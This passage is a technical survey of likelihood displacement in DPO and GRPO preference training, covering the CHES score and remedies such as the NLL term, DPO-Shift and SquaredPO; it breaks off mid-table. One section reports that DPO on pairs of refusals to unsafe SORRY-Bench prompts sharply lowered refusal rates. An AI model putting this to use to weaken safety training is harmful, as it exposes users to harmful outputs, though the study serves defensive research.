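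DPO eventually lowered the likelihood of all the tracked responses, although the likelihood of preferred responses sometimes rose first. Dispreferred responses fell in likelihood faster than their paraphrases, while preferred responses fell more slowly than their paraphrases. Paraphrases of dispreferred responses also fell faster than paraphrases of preferred ones, although the model had not trained on either set of paraphrases. The margin between preferred and dispreferred responses kept growing throughout.

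To find where the missing probability went, the researchers summed the log-probabilities of the most likely next token at every position in each preferred response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. In the SFT runs, the log-probability of the preferred response itself rose more slowly, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens do not necessarily form a sensible answer together, because each one continues the preferred text, not the other likely tokens. But the rise shows that the model's predictions had become much more concentrated, which could explain why models sometimes repeat themselves after long DPO training.

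The likelihood of the responses also fell faster when DPO followed ten passes of SFT than when it followed one or none. The squeezing account predicts this, since long SFT makes predictions more peaked and dispreferred responses even less likely. The experiments are good evidence of where the probability went, but weaker evidence that squeezing moved it there, because DPO changed the hidden representations as well as the output layer in all of these runs.

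#### Fine-tuning on both responses first

If pushing down unlikely responses causes the damage, making those responses more likely beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses from HH-RLHF, then ran ordinary DPO. They compared it with a model that had the usual SFT on preferred responses only. In the model fine-tuned on both, the likelihoods of other responses fell more slowly during DPO, and the most likely tokens gained less probability.

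Two judge models compared the answers to 1,000 test questions. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the model trained on both responses.

| Passes of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The new method also trains on dispreferred responses and, as expected, gave slightly worse answers before DPO. After DPO it gave better answers, though the size of its lead varied between judges. The test covered one small model, excluded degenerate answers, and gave the new method twice as many SFT examples, so reduced squeezing may not account for the whole gain. The method also looks riskier for mathematics than for HH-RLHF, where both responses in a pair are often reasonable. Fine-tuning on a wrong solution teaches the model to write wrong solutions, which DPO would then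 have to undo.

### How similar answers can promote the opposite one

Displacement can also occur when the dispreferred response is likely. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the output layer. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of its output vector with the hidden state. When both responses are single tokens, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the dispreferred token's.

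In this example the model should prefer "No" to "Never". The difference between their output vectors is (0, −0.8), and the table shows the effect of moving the hidden state by that amount. The starting probabilities are invented.

| Token | Output vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0.2) | −0.16 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Never | (1, 1) | −0.8 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
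| Yes | (−1, −1) | +0.8 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

The gap between No and Never has widened by 0.64, so the loss has improved, but No has become less likely and the probability of Yes has doubled. No and Never share their first entry, which probably represents something like "a negative answer", and the subtraction removes it. The remaining direction is almost at right angles to No and much closer to Yes.

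The example changes only the hidden state, but training also changes the output vectors, which pushes the preferred token up by an amount that grows with the squared length of the hidden state. In an example this small, that push would reverse the fall. In a real model, either effect can be stronger. Razin and colleagues did find the relevant geometry in the models they tested. For every pair of tokens, the part of the difference vector at right angles to the preferred token's output vector was longer than the part along it.

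#### Training on a single prompt

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on long responses, large datasets, limited model capacity or the SFT stage. To test whether any of these was necessary, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They first trained the model with one pass of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, then ran 100 steps of DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1. They repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of answers and averaged the results.

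| Model | Preferred / dispreferred | Largest fall in the preferred token | Main tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
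| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. The largest drop was harmless, because the probability moved to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. Probability moved to words with a different meaning mainly when the preferred and dispreferred words were close in meaning, as with "No" and "Never". Preferred tokens also lost probability when the SFT stage was skipped and when IPO replaced DPO, although several of the drops under IPO were very small.

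These figures give the largest fall between any two training steps, not the change from start to finish. In many runs the preferred token rose steeply first, and in some it finished well above its starting point. For example, when Gemma-2B learned to prefer No to Never, No was still among the tokens that had gained most after 100 steps. The shift to the opposite meaning could also be temporary. In the OLMo-1B runs with the same two words, Yes had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 100 other forms of "no" had gained the most. The experiment shows that displacement can happen with one prompt and one token, but not that such a model usually ends up giving the opposite answer.

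### Scoring whole responses with CHES

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues looked for a measure that could identify the risky pairs before training. Comparing full gradients for every pair would be expensive, but the part of the gradient that belongs to the output vectors has a simple form. At each position, it multiplies the hidden state by the prediction error, a vector that holds $1 - p$ for the token in the response and $-p$ for every other token. For this part of the gradient, the inner product of the two responses is

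$$\sum_{k} \sum_{k'} \alpha_{k,k'} \, \langle h^w_k, h^l_{k'} \rangle$$

Here $h^w_k$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts token $k$ of the preferred response, $h^l_{k'}$ is the same for the dispreferred response, and $\alpha_{k,k'}$ is the inner product of the two prediction errors. The coefficients lie between −2 and 2. In the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, more than 69 per cent of them were positive on average, so they set them all to 1. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

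$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and dispreferred responses. The score is the first-order condition with these sums in place of the gradients. If $H_w$ is (1, 0) and $H_l$ is (2, 1), as in the two-parameter example, the score is 2 − 1 = 1. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. The formula leaves out so much that the sign of the score does not reliably show whether that likelihood will fall, so the score is more useful for ranking pairs within a dataset.

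The raw score depends heavily on length. Hidden states from different responses nearly always have a positive inner product (over 99 per cent of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so each extra token in the dispreferred response tends to raise the score. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a preferred response of 100 tokens and a dispreferred one of 200 would score 100 × 200 − 100² = 10,000. With the lengths reversed, the score would be −20,000. To avoid selecting pairs by length, Razin and colleagues also define a normalised version, which uses the mean hidden state of each response instead of the sum. Both pairs would then score zero.

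The researchers tested the raw CHES score on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, a smaller set of human preferences. They ranked the pairs by score for a given model, took groups of 512 pairs from the bottom, the top and three points in between, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the ranking perfectly predicted how the likelihood of the preferred responses changed. Their likelihood rose in the groups with low scores, and fell further the higher a group's scores were. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar. Calculating the scores takes one forward pass over the dataset, which is much less computation than a trial run.

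Two simpler measures, edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other) and the inner product of the final hidden states, failed the same test. For almost every group chosen by these measures, the preferred responses became more likely on average. This result qualifies the common warning against pairs that barely differ in wording. Earlier controlled experiments had linked small edit distances to displacement, and a mathematics dataset in which each pair differs by one sign or digit may resemble those experiments more than it resembles UltraFeedback. For general chat data, though, similar wording is a poor predictor of displacement, and two refusals with few words in common can be riskier than two similarly worded sentences with different meanings.

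### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. The preferred response's likelihood curve looks the same in both cases. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement is probably benign in many ordinary runs.

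Their clearest catastrophic case comes from safety training. They trained on 85 per cent of a set of 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to compliance. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70 per cent of the pairs contained two refusals.

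One pass of DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less often, even though the training's only purpose was to increase refusals. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, with similar drops on the test prompts. As in the No and Never example, training the models to prefer one refusal to another made refusal itself less likely. The drop may be this large partly because of the learning rate, which was the highest that kept training stable and ten times the one that Ren and Sutherland used.

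These pairs were on-policy, so the dispreferred responses can't have been especially unlikely under the starting model. Razin and colleagues also trained on off-policy pairs, labelled by people, in which the preferred response refused and the dispreferred one complied. With these pairs, the preferred responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not fall. This is evidence against the idea that on-policy sampling protects a model from displacement. How clearly the two responses differed in what they did mattered more than who wrote them.

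#### Filtering compared with an added SFT term

Razin and colleagues tried two remedies on the original pairs. The first kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores. The second kept all the pairs and added an SFT loss on the preferred response. Both prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Filtering worked about as well when they kept up to 15 per cent of the pairs, but the drop returned when they kept more.

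This is encouraging for filtering, but it is not a clean comparison of the two remedies. Five per cent of the training pairs is only about 18, less than one full batch, so the filtered run involved far less training than the run with the SFT term. The pairs with low scores also tended to contain one refusal and one harmful answer, while pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers scored higher. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of harmful answers, lowered refusal rates in both cases. A developer who already has labels might therefore get much of the benefit by removing pairs whose responses are both refusals or both harmful answers. These results do not show whether CHES filtering improves general chat or mathematics, and Razin and colleagues leave the question open for chat.

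They suggest that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics, because only a few responses are correct. This seems too strong, since probability can move from one correct written solution to another, as it probably did in Yan and colleagues' best run. The claim is more plausible for short answers, where nearly every alternative to the correct number is wrong.

### What the theories simplify

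Razin and colleagues treat every hidden state as a separate parameter that training can set freely. In a real network, hidden states come from shared layers, so changing one changes many others. Their theorems also give only the direction of change at a single moment, under very small steps, and do not predict the whole curve. Their own single-prompt runs include both rises and falls within 100 steps. In their proof of squeezing, Ren and Sutherland fix the hidden states and consider only the downward push. In their wider account, they assume that the influence of one training example on others stays relatively stable during fine-tuning. They checked this assumption with indirect measurements, because calculating the influence exactly takes too much computation for a language model.

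Most of the theory also concerns one pair at a time, whereas a real batch contains many. Razin and colleagues worked out how training on a second pair affects the first when responses are single tokens. It usually makes the first pair's preferred token less likely if that token is the second pair's dispreferred one. But this can also happen when the pairs have no tokens in common. If the first prompt already makes the second pair's preferred token likelier than its dispreferred one, training on the second pair shifts probability towards its own preferred token after both prompts, and the first pair's preferred token loses some. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a preferred response became more likely in training on a single pair, but many became less likely after a step on a whole batch.

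The two accounts still differ on how much squeezing contributes. Ren and Sutherland see no contradiction between them and leave the details to later work. The first-order condition is compatible with both, since an unlikely dispreferred response makes $g_l$ longer and one similar to the preferred response aligns it with $g_w$. The evidence for similarity is stronger, because the CHES score predicted before training which groups of pairs would make the preferred response less likely, and Ren and Sutherland's experiments did not include a test of that kind. However, the models in both studies had no more than 8 billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

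### The same effect in GRPO

GRPO also lowers the likelihood of responses that score below their group's average, so it can run into the same problem. In the earlier example of one right answer among four, the upward push on the right answer equals the three downward pushes combined. If we ignore the KL penalty, clipping and any adjustment for length, the right answer becomes less likely when the average inner product of its gradient with the wrong answers' gradients exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. This is the same as the DPO condition, except that it averages over the wrong answers instead of using a single dispreferred response.

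*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that the effect appears frequently in practice, and calls it lazy likelihood displacement. This definition is broader than the one for DPO because it includes correct responses that become only marginally more likely, as well as those that become less likely. A GRPO run can therefore show the effect without any fall in likelihood.

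The causes also appear to be the same. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) analyses models that call tools, such as a search engine, while they answer. Its theorem identifies two kinds of incorrect response that limit the rise in the likelihood of correct responses or lower it: those to which the model gives a low probability, and those that it represents in much the same way as correct ones. GRPO should train on the first kind less often than DPO does on a fixed dataset, because it keeps sampling from the current model. This sampling does nothing to reduce the second kind, since a wrong solution to a mathematics problem often resembles a correct one for most of its length.

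*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) compared standard GRPO with a version that trained only on correct responses, and found that including incorrect responses can make the correct ones harder to learn. It proposes keeping the incorrect responses, because they may help the model explore other solutions, but reducing the influence of the individual tokens in them that do the most harm.

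## Keeping the preferred response likely, and whether that helps

The most direct way to stop the preferred response from becoming less likely is to add a second loss that pushes its likelihood up. This loss, called the NLL term, is the negative log-likelihood that SFT minimizes, applied to the preferred response of each pair. Shi and colleagues list Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models whose developers used it. Later remedies change the DPO loss itself or how each training step follows it. Most of them improve the likelihood curves, but the evidence that this also produces better models is much more mixed.

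### The NLL term in Iterative RPO

The best-known case for the NLL term comes from mathematics. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on its own solutions to GSM8K problems. The model sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and a program marked each one right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known one. The researchers added the dataset's human-written solution to the right ones, so that every problem had at least one, and dropped problems on which the model had made no mistakes. They then formed ten pairs for each remaining problem, each with a right solution preferred to a wrong one, for a total of 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

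The loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred solution. After trying four values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2, the researchers settled on 1, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The method is iterative because the trained model then samples new solutions to the same problems, becomes the new reference model, and trains again.

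They ran the same experiment on MATH and on ARC's science questions. Each column of the table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of models trained and tested on that column's dataset.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with the NLL term, one round | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
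| DPO with the NLL term, last round | 81.6 | 20.8 | 86.7 |

On the same GSM8K pairs, DPO reached 61.8 per cent accuracy and DPO with the NLL term reached 73.1. Further rounds also helped, and not only by supplying more data: doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave 74.8 per cent, while a second round with fresh samples gave 78.0. These results date from 2024 and come from a model that initially solved little more than half of GSM8K's grade-school problems. A current model would have far less room to improve on them.

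On GSM8K, DPO alone made the preferred solutions less likely, especially when training started from the SFT model. Adding the NLL term made them more likely. The margin between preferred and dispreferred solutions grew with or without the term. SFT trained only on the preferred solutions, but it also raised the log-likelihood of the dispreferred ones, and the two stayed close together. Pang and colleagues suggest that this is why SFT scored so much lower than their method.

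The other two datasets do not fit well with the explanation that DPO did badly because the preferred solutions became less likely. On MATH, DPO hardly changed the log-likelihood of the preferred solutions, and accuracy still did not improve. On ARC, the log-likelihood also hardly changed, yet DPO alone achieved five of the seven points that the full loss gained in one round.

Adding the separate gains from SFT and DPO explains the results about as well. On GSM8K, SFT gained 9.6 points over the starting model and DPO gained 6.2, which add up to 15.8, while the combined loss gained 17.5. The separate gains add up to 7.0 on ARC and 4.2 on MATH, where the combined loss gained 7.0 and 5.2. So the NLL term may help mainly because it trains the model on correct solutions, as SFT does, with the higher likelihood as a by-product. But running SFT first and DPO afterwards gave lower scores on GSM8K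 and MATH than either method alone, so the NLL term has to act during preference training, as one would expect if it protects something that DPO would otherwise damage.

#### When the term takes effect

The NLL term is weaker than the DPO loss at first but stronger later. For a preferred response of 200 tokens, with $\alpha$ at 1, it pushes the log-likelihood upward with a weight of 1/200, or 0.005. The DPO loss pushes with $\beta$ times the pair's weight, which at the start is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, ten times as large. By the time the scaled margin reaches 3.8, the DPO push has shrunk to about 0.002, less than half the NLL push. Because the NLL push continues after the DPO push has nearly vanished, it can reverse an early fall in the log-likelihood.

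*Rethinking DPO* points out that the NLL term ignores the reference model, so a large $\alpha$ can pull the trained model away from it, contrary to DPO's original purpose. A small $\alpha$ may not stop the preferred response's likelihood from falling, which makes the right value hard to find. Pang and colleagues drew their pairs mostly from the model being trained, so both responses were fairly likely to begin with. They leave open whether the term is necessary when the responses come from elsewhere.

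### Less weight on the dispreferred response

Instead of pushing the preferred response up, one can push the dispreferred response down less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply its part of the loss by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - f\,\Delta_l)\big)$$

When $f = 1$, this is ordinary DPO. ACPO computes a similar coefficient for each pair, whereas here the developer fixes $f$ in advance or changes it steadily during training.

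The two-parameter example with gradients $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$ shows a drawback of the change. The table gives the effect of the first training step.

| $f$ | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1.00c | −3.00c | +2.00c |
| 0.95 | −0.90c | −2.75c | +1.85c |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.50c | +0.50c |
| 0.4 | +0.20c | 0 | +0.20c |

With $f$ at 0.5, the preferred response stops falling, but the margin grows only a quarter as fast. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a single training step, lowering $f$ helps the preferred response if the two gradients have a positive inner product, and slows the growth of the margin if that inner product is smaller than the squared length of $g_l$. The trade-off arises when both conditions hold. On the UltraFeedback test pairs with a Llama 3 8B model, they found that lowering $f$ would help the preferred response in 71.4 per cent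 of cases and slow the growth of the margin in 81.7 per cent. When they raised $f$ to 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on UltraFeedback and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn chat questions that a judge model scores from 1 to 10. Of 16 settings for $f$, seven beat DPO with Llama and three with Qwen. Only two beat it with both models, and in those two $f$ varied between 0.95 and 1 during training. Strong protection lowered scores. With $f$ fixed at 0.5, Llama scored 6.12, compared with 6.51 for DPO, and Qwen scored 6.15, compared with 6.88.

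They also measured perplexity on held-out preferred responses. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a lower value means that the model gives the text a higher probability per token. Perplexity was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after training with $f$ at 0.95, which correspond to typical probabilities per token of about 0.05 and 0.22. But with $f$ at 0.95, Llama scored slightly lower on MT-Bench than it did with DPO, and Qwen scored the same.

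Yang and colleagues argue that MT-Bench does not measure what their method is meant to improve. In their direct comparison, DPO-Shift beat DPO when $f$ was close to 1. But they gave the judge the dataset's answer and asked it to consider how close each response came to that answer, which favours whichever method keeps the dataset's answers likely.

### Controlling the two gradients separately

The NLL term and DPO-Shift turn out to be two ways of adjusting one quantity. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that a wide range of preference losses move the parameters along

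$$d_w\, g_w - d_l\, g_l$$

and differ only in the two positive numbers $d_w$ and $d_l$. DPO makes them equal. The NLL term increases $d_w$, and DPO-Shift reduces $d_l$. If the gradients have a positive inner product, the preferred response does not fall and the dispreferred response does not rise as long as

$$\frac{\langle g_w, g_l \rangle}{\|g_w\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{\|g_l\|^2}{\langle g_w, g_l \rangle}$$

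Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. If the ratio is below the band, both responses become less likely, and if it is above, both become more likely. In the two-parameter example the band runs from 2 to 2.5. DPO has a ratio of 1, so both responses become less likely. Adding the NLL term from the 200-token example gives a ratio of 1.1 at the start, which is still below the band, and about 3.3 at a scaled margin of 3.8, which is above it. A fixed $\alpha$ therefore can't keep a pair inside the band throughout training. The band also narrows as the two gradients become more alike, so the pairs most at risk of displacement are the hardest to balance.

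Their remedy, reward calibration, steers the ratio towards the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, which is $r^* = \|g_l\| / \|g_w\|$. If the current ratio is $r$, it multiplies the two gradients by

$$\sqrt{r^*/r} \quad \text{(preferred)}, \qquad \sqrt{r/r^*} \quad \text{(dispreferred)}$$

In the example, $r^*$ is 2.24, so the preferred gradient grows by half and the dispreferred one shrinks by a third. The value of the loss stays the same. To save computation, Chen and colleagues estimate the gradient lengths from the last layer and average them over recent steps. A run on Mistral-7B took 11.4 hours instead of 11.

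The models were trained on UltraFeedback, a chat dataset, and tested on six benchmarks that are not chat. The table shows four of these benchmarks and the average over all six. Each cell gives the score without calibration and then with it. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. SimPO is a preference loss that uses no reference model and divides log-likelihoods by length.

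| Model and loss | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge | MATH | GSM8K | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 11.7 / 30.3 | 22.7 / 60.9 | 2.9 / 2.7 | 37.6 / 38.2 | 24.3 / 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 30.3 / 30.2 | 60.9 / 61.2 | 2.8 / 2.3 | 37.7 / 37.8 | 36.4 / 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.3 / 44.8 | 67.5 / 67.3 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 34.7 / 35.7 | 44.8 / 45.3 |

Calibration improved DPO on Mistral-7B by 12 points, but the uncalibrated run had plainly gone wrong. It scored 22.7 on ARC-Challenge, which is worse than guessing among four options. It did as well as the other models on GSM8K and MATH, so the fault seems to have affected multiple-choice questions rather than ability in general. A failed run with another loss, DDRO, had exactly the same scores on three of the benchmarks, as might happen if both models kept choosing the same option. Calibration may well have prevented the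 failure, which would be useful, but this is little evidence that it improves runs that already work.

When the uncalibrated run was stable, calibration usually changed the average by less than half a point. For DPO, no change in mathematics scores exceeded the standard error on either model. Chen and colleagues describe the method as most useful for unstable runs, and their results support this.

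### Changing the penalty for leaving the reference model

The derivation of DPO begins with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to that choice. An f-divergence generalises the KL divergence by applying some function $f$ to the ratio $t = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ and averaging over the reference model's responses. (This $f$ has nothing to do with the coefficient in DPO-Shift.) With such a penalty, the same derivation gives

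$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big)$$

The KL divergence corresponds to $f(t) = t \log t$, which yields DPO. Earlier work had required $f$ to be convex (bowl-shaped). Pipano and colleagues show that for reasonably smooth functions it is enough that $f'(t)$ decreases without bound as $t$ approaches zero.

To prevent displacement, $f$ must meet a further condition. The loss for a prompt contains only the two responses in the pair, so a penalty that covered only those two would give exactly the same loss. Under that weaker penalty, if some response outside the pair has a higher reward, the best model gives both responses at most $c$ times their reference probability, where $c$ is the point at which $f$ is lowest. For the KL divergence, $c$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37. Pipano and colleagues therefore look for functions for which $c$ is at least 1. They prove that this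 is necessary for preventing displacement but not that it is sufficient.

Their choice is $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which they call SquaredPO. Because $\log t$ is the change in log-likelihood $\Delta$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_w e^{-\Delta_w} - \beta\,\Delta_l e^{-\Delta_l}\big)$$

A fall in log-likelihood now changes the implicit reward much more than in DPO. A response that has lost 2 units of log-likelihood has an implicit reward of $-14.8\beta$ instead of $-2\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.01, as in the experiments, DPO needs a margin of 380 to reach a scaled margin of 3.8. SquaredPO reaches it once the dispreferred response has lost about 4.5 units, even if the preferred one has not moved. The pair then has little further influence on training, so neither response moves far. A rise changes the implicit reward less than in DPO, and raising the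 preferred response by more than 1 unit does not reduce the loss further.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over pairs of Reddit summaries, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those of the starting model.

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Preferred responses still became less likely with SquaredPO, but by less than with DPO. Of the preferred responses whose likelihood fell in the first training pass, 99.63 per cent kept falling in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.21 per cent under SquaredPO.

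SquaredPO limits the damage from training too long. But a win rate of 51 per cent means that the model hardly improved on its starting point, and a method that keeps a model close to that point will also keep it from getting worse. A larger $\beta$ would also make DPO stop sooner, so a comparison at one value of $\beta$ doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the new penalty. After a single pass through the data, which many developers use, SquaredPO and DPO scored about the same on general chat, with 29.2 and 29.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.92 each on MT-Bench.

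Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, reach a similar diagnosis by a different argument. They split the DPO loss into a part that depends on the preference labels and a penalty that does not, and show that the loss does not determine the absolute level of the log-likelihoods because it computes the penalty only on labelled responses. Their method, PRO, adds one artificial item to the comparison, which represents all responses not in the data. Any particular response is so improbable that this item has a probability of almost exactly 1 before and after training. Comparing each labelled response with this nearly constant probability discourages the likelihoods of both responses from drifting in the same direction.

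### Sharpness-aware steps

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss and change the point at which the program computes its gradient. Sharpness-aware minimization first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. This favours regions where the loss is flat, so that small changes to the parameters matter little. The full method nearly doubles the cost of training. Luo and colleagues move only the output layer $W$ and leave the other parameters $\theta$ in place:

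$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\!\left(W + \rho\, \frac{\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\|\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\|},\; \theta\right)$$

The constant $\rho$ sets the distance. This version, logits-SAM, added 2 to 3 per cent to the training time of Pythia-2.8B.

The method counteracts the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an unlikely output raises that of the most likely one. Its correction reduces the most likely output's gain and returns a little probability to the others. In the earlier example with three outputs, a step against the dispreferred output alone cut the preferred output's probability from 0.08 to 0.038. With a correction of strength 1 in the method's formula for the logits, it falls to 0.043. This is a modest improvement, and the theory behind it assumes fixed hidden states, as Ren and Sutherland's proof does. In actual training runs with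 GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method raised the likelihood of preferred responses and kept the models' most confident outputs from becoming more likely.

Luo and colleagues also measured the quality of the answers. With Pythia-2.8B trained on HH-RLHF, the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses rose from 56.4 to 60.5 per cent. With Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback, the score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 13.1 to 13.9, and the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, rose from 19.0 to 23.1. The gains depend on $\rho$. On HH-RLHF, the win rate against the SFT model was 70.5 per cent for DPO and 72.3 with $\rho$ at 0.0001, but it dropped to 69.5 when $\rho$ was ten times smaller and 68.5 when it was ten times larger. The headline figures use the best of these values, so they probably overstate the gains somewhat.

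Their refusal experiment is more informative because it measures a behaviour that displacement is known to harm. They trained Gemma-2B-IT on its own responses to unsafe prompts, as Razin and colleagues had, and counted refusals on the test prompts.

| Method | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 72.3% |
| DPO | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 75.4% |
| DPO after CHES filtering | 78.5% |
| Both | 87.7% |

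Filtering changes the data and logits-SAM changes the training step, so it makes sense that the two work well together. But there was little damage to repair in this run, since DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts by only 3.5 points, compared with about 26 in Razin and colleagues' experiment with the same model.

### Whether a higher likelihood means a better model

Iterative RPO suggests that a higher likelihood for preferred responses goes with better results, but Shi and colleagues found no reliable link in their Command R models. Their best results often came at likelihoods in the middle of the range. When they plotted win probability against the log-likelihood of preferred responses, a curve fitted the points with about a quarter less error than a straight line for both model sizes.

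They also tested the NLL term directly, with three values of $\beta$ and four weights for the term. It barely changed the win probability when it barely changed the likelihood of preferred responses, and the model could end up worse when the term raised that likelihood. They conclude that the term can control likelihood, but the developer still has to work out what level is best.

They attribute this to more diverse answers. Models that gave the preferred responses a lower likelihood used a wider range of word sequences, and up to a point this went with a higher win probability. Beyond that point, answers became erratic. In contrast, scores on two sets of trivia-style questions that test factual recall, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, rose with the likelihood of the preferred responses. Answer length does not seem to explain the results, since it had no significant correlation with likelihood.

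This difference between tasks may explain why the two studies' results differ. A GSM8K problem has one right answer, and the solutions that Pang and colleagues made more likely had all reached it. A chat prompt has many good answers, and the preferred one only has to be better than a single alternative, so making it very likely can make other equally good answers less likely. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment here varied the task while keeping the model, the source of the pairs and the loss the same.

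A higher likelihood does not always help in mathematics either. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell as the official MATH solutions became more likely. The effect may depend on whether the model could have written the solutions itself, which was true of most of the solutions Pang and colleagues used but not of the official MATH solutions.

The length of training also matters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related loss) in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. In the summary experiment of Pipano and colleagues, DPO was slightly ahead after one pass and far behind after four. A modest fall in the likelihood of preferred responses during a single pass is therefore weak evidence of a problem. A fall that continues through several passes is a reason to check the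 model's actual answers.

A more recent result supports keeping the preferred response likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compared models' benchmark scores after preference training with those of the reference model. Its method, N-DPO, reduced displacement and preserved the scores better than DPO did. It raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by more than 3 per cent, but slightly lowered that of Mistral-7B-Instruct, though by less than DPO did. DPO with an added SFT loss, the oldest and simplest remedy, did about as well as N-DPO on these benchmarks.

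For problems with checkable answers, adding the NLL term is a sensible default if the preferred solutions are correct and resemble what the model already writes. For chat, the case for any of these remedies is weaker, and a single pass of ordinary DPO is a reasonable starting point. In both cases, task scores are a better basis for choosing between checkpoints than the likelihood of the preferred responses, which can rise greatly without improving the answers.

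### Tests outside the training domain

The remedies differ in how far their tests reach beyond the training data.

| Remedy | Training data | Tests | Outside the training domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
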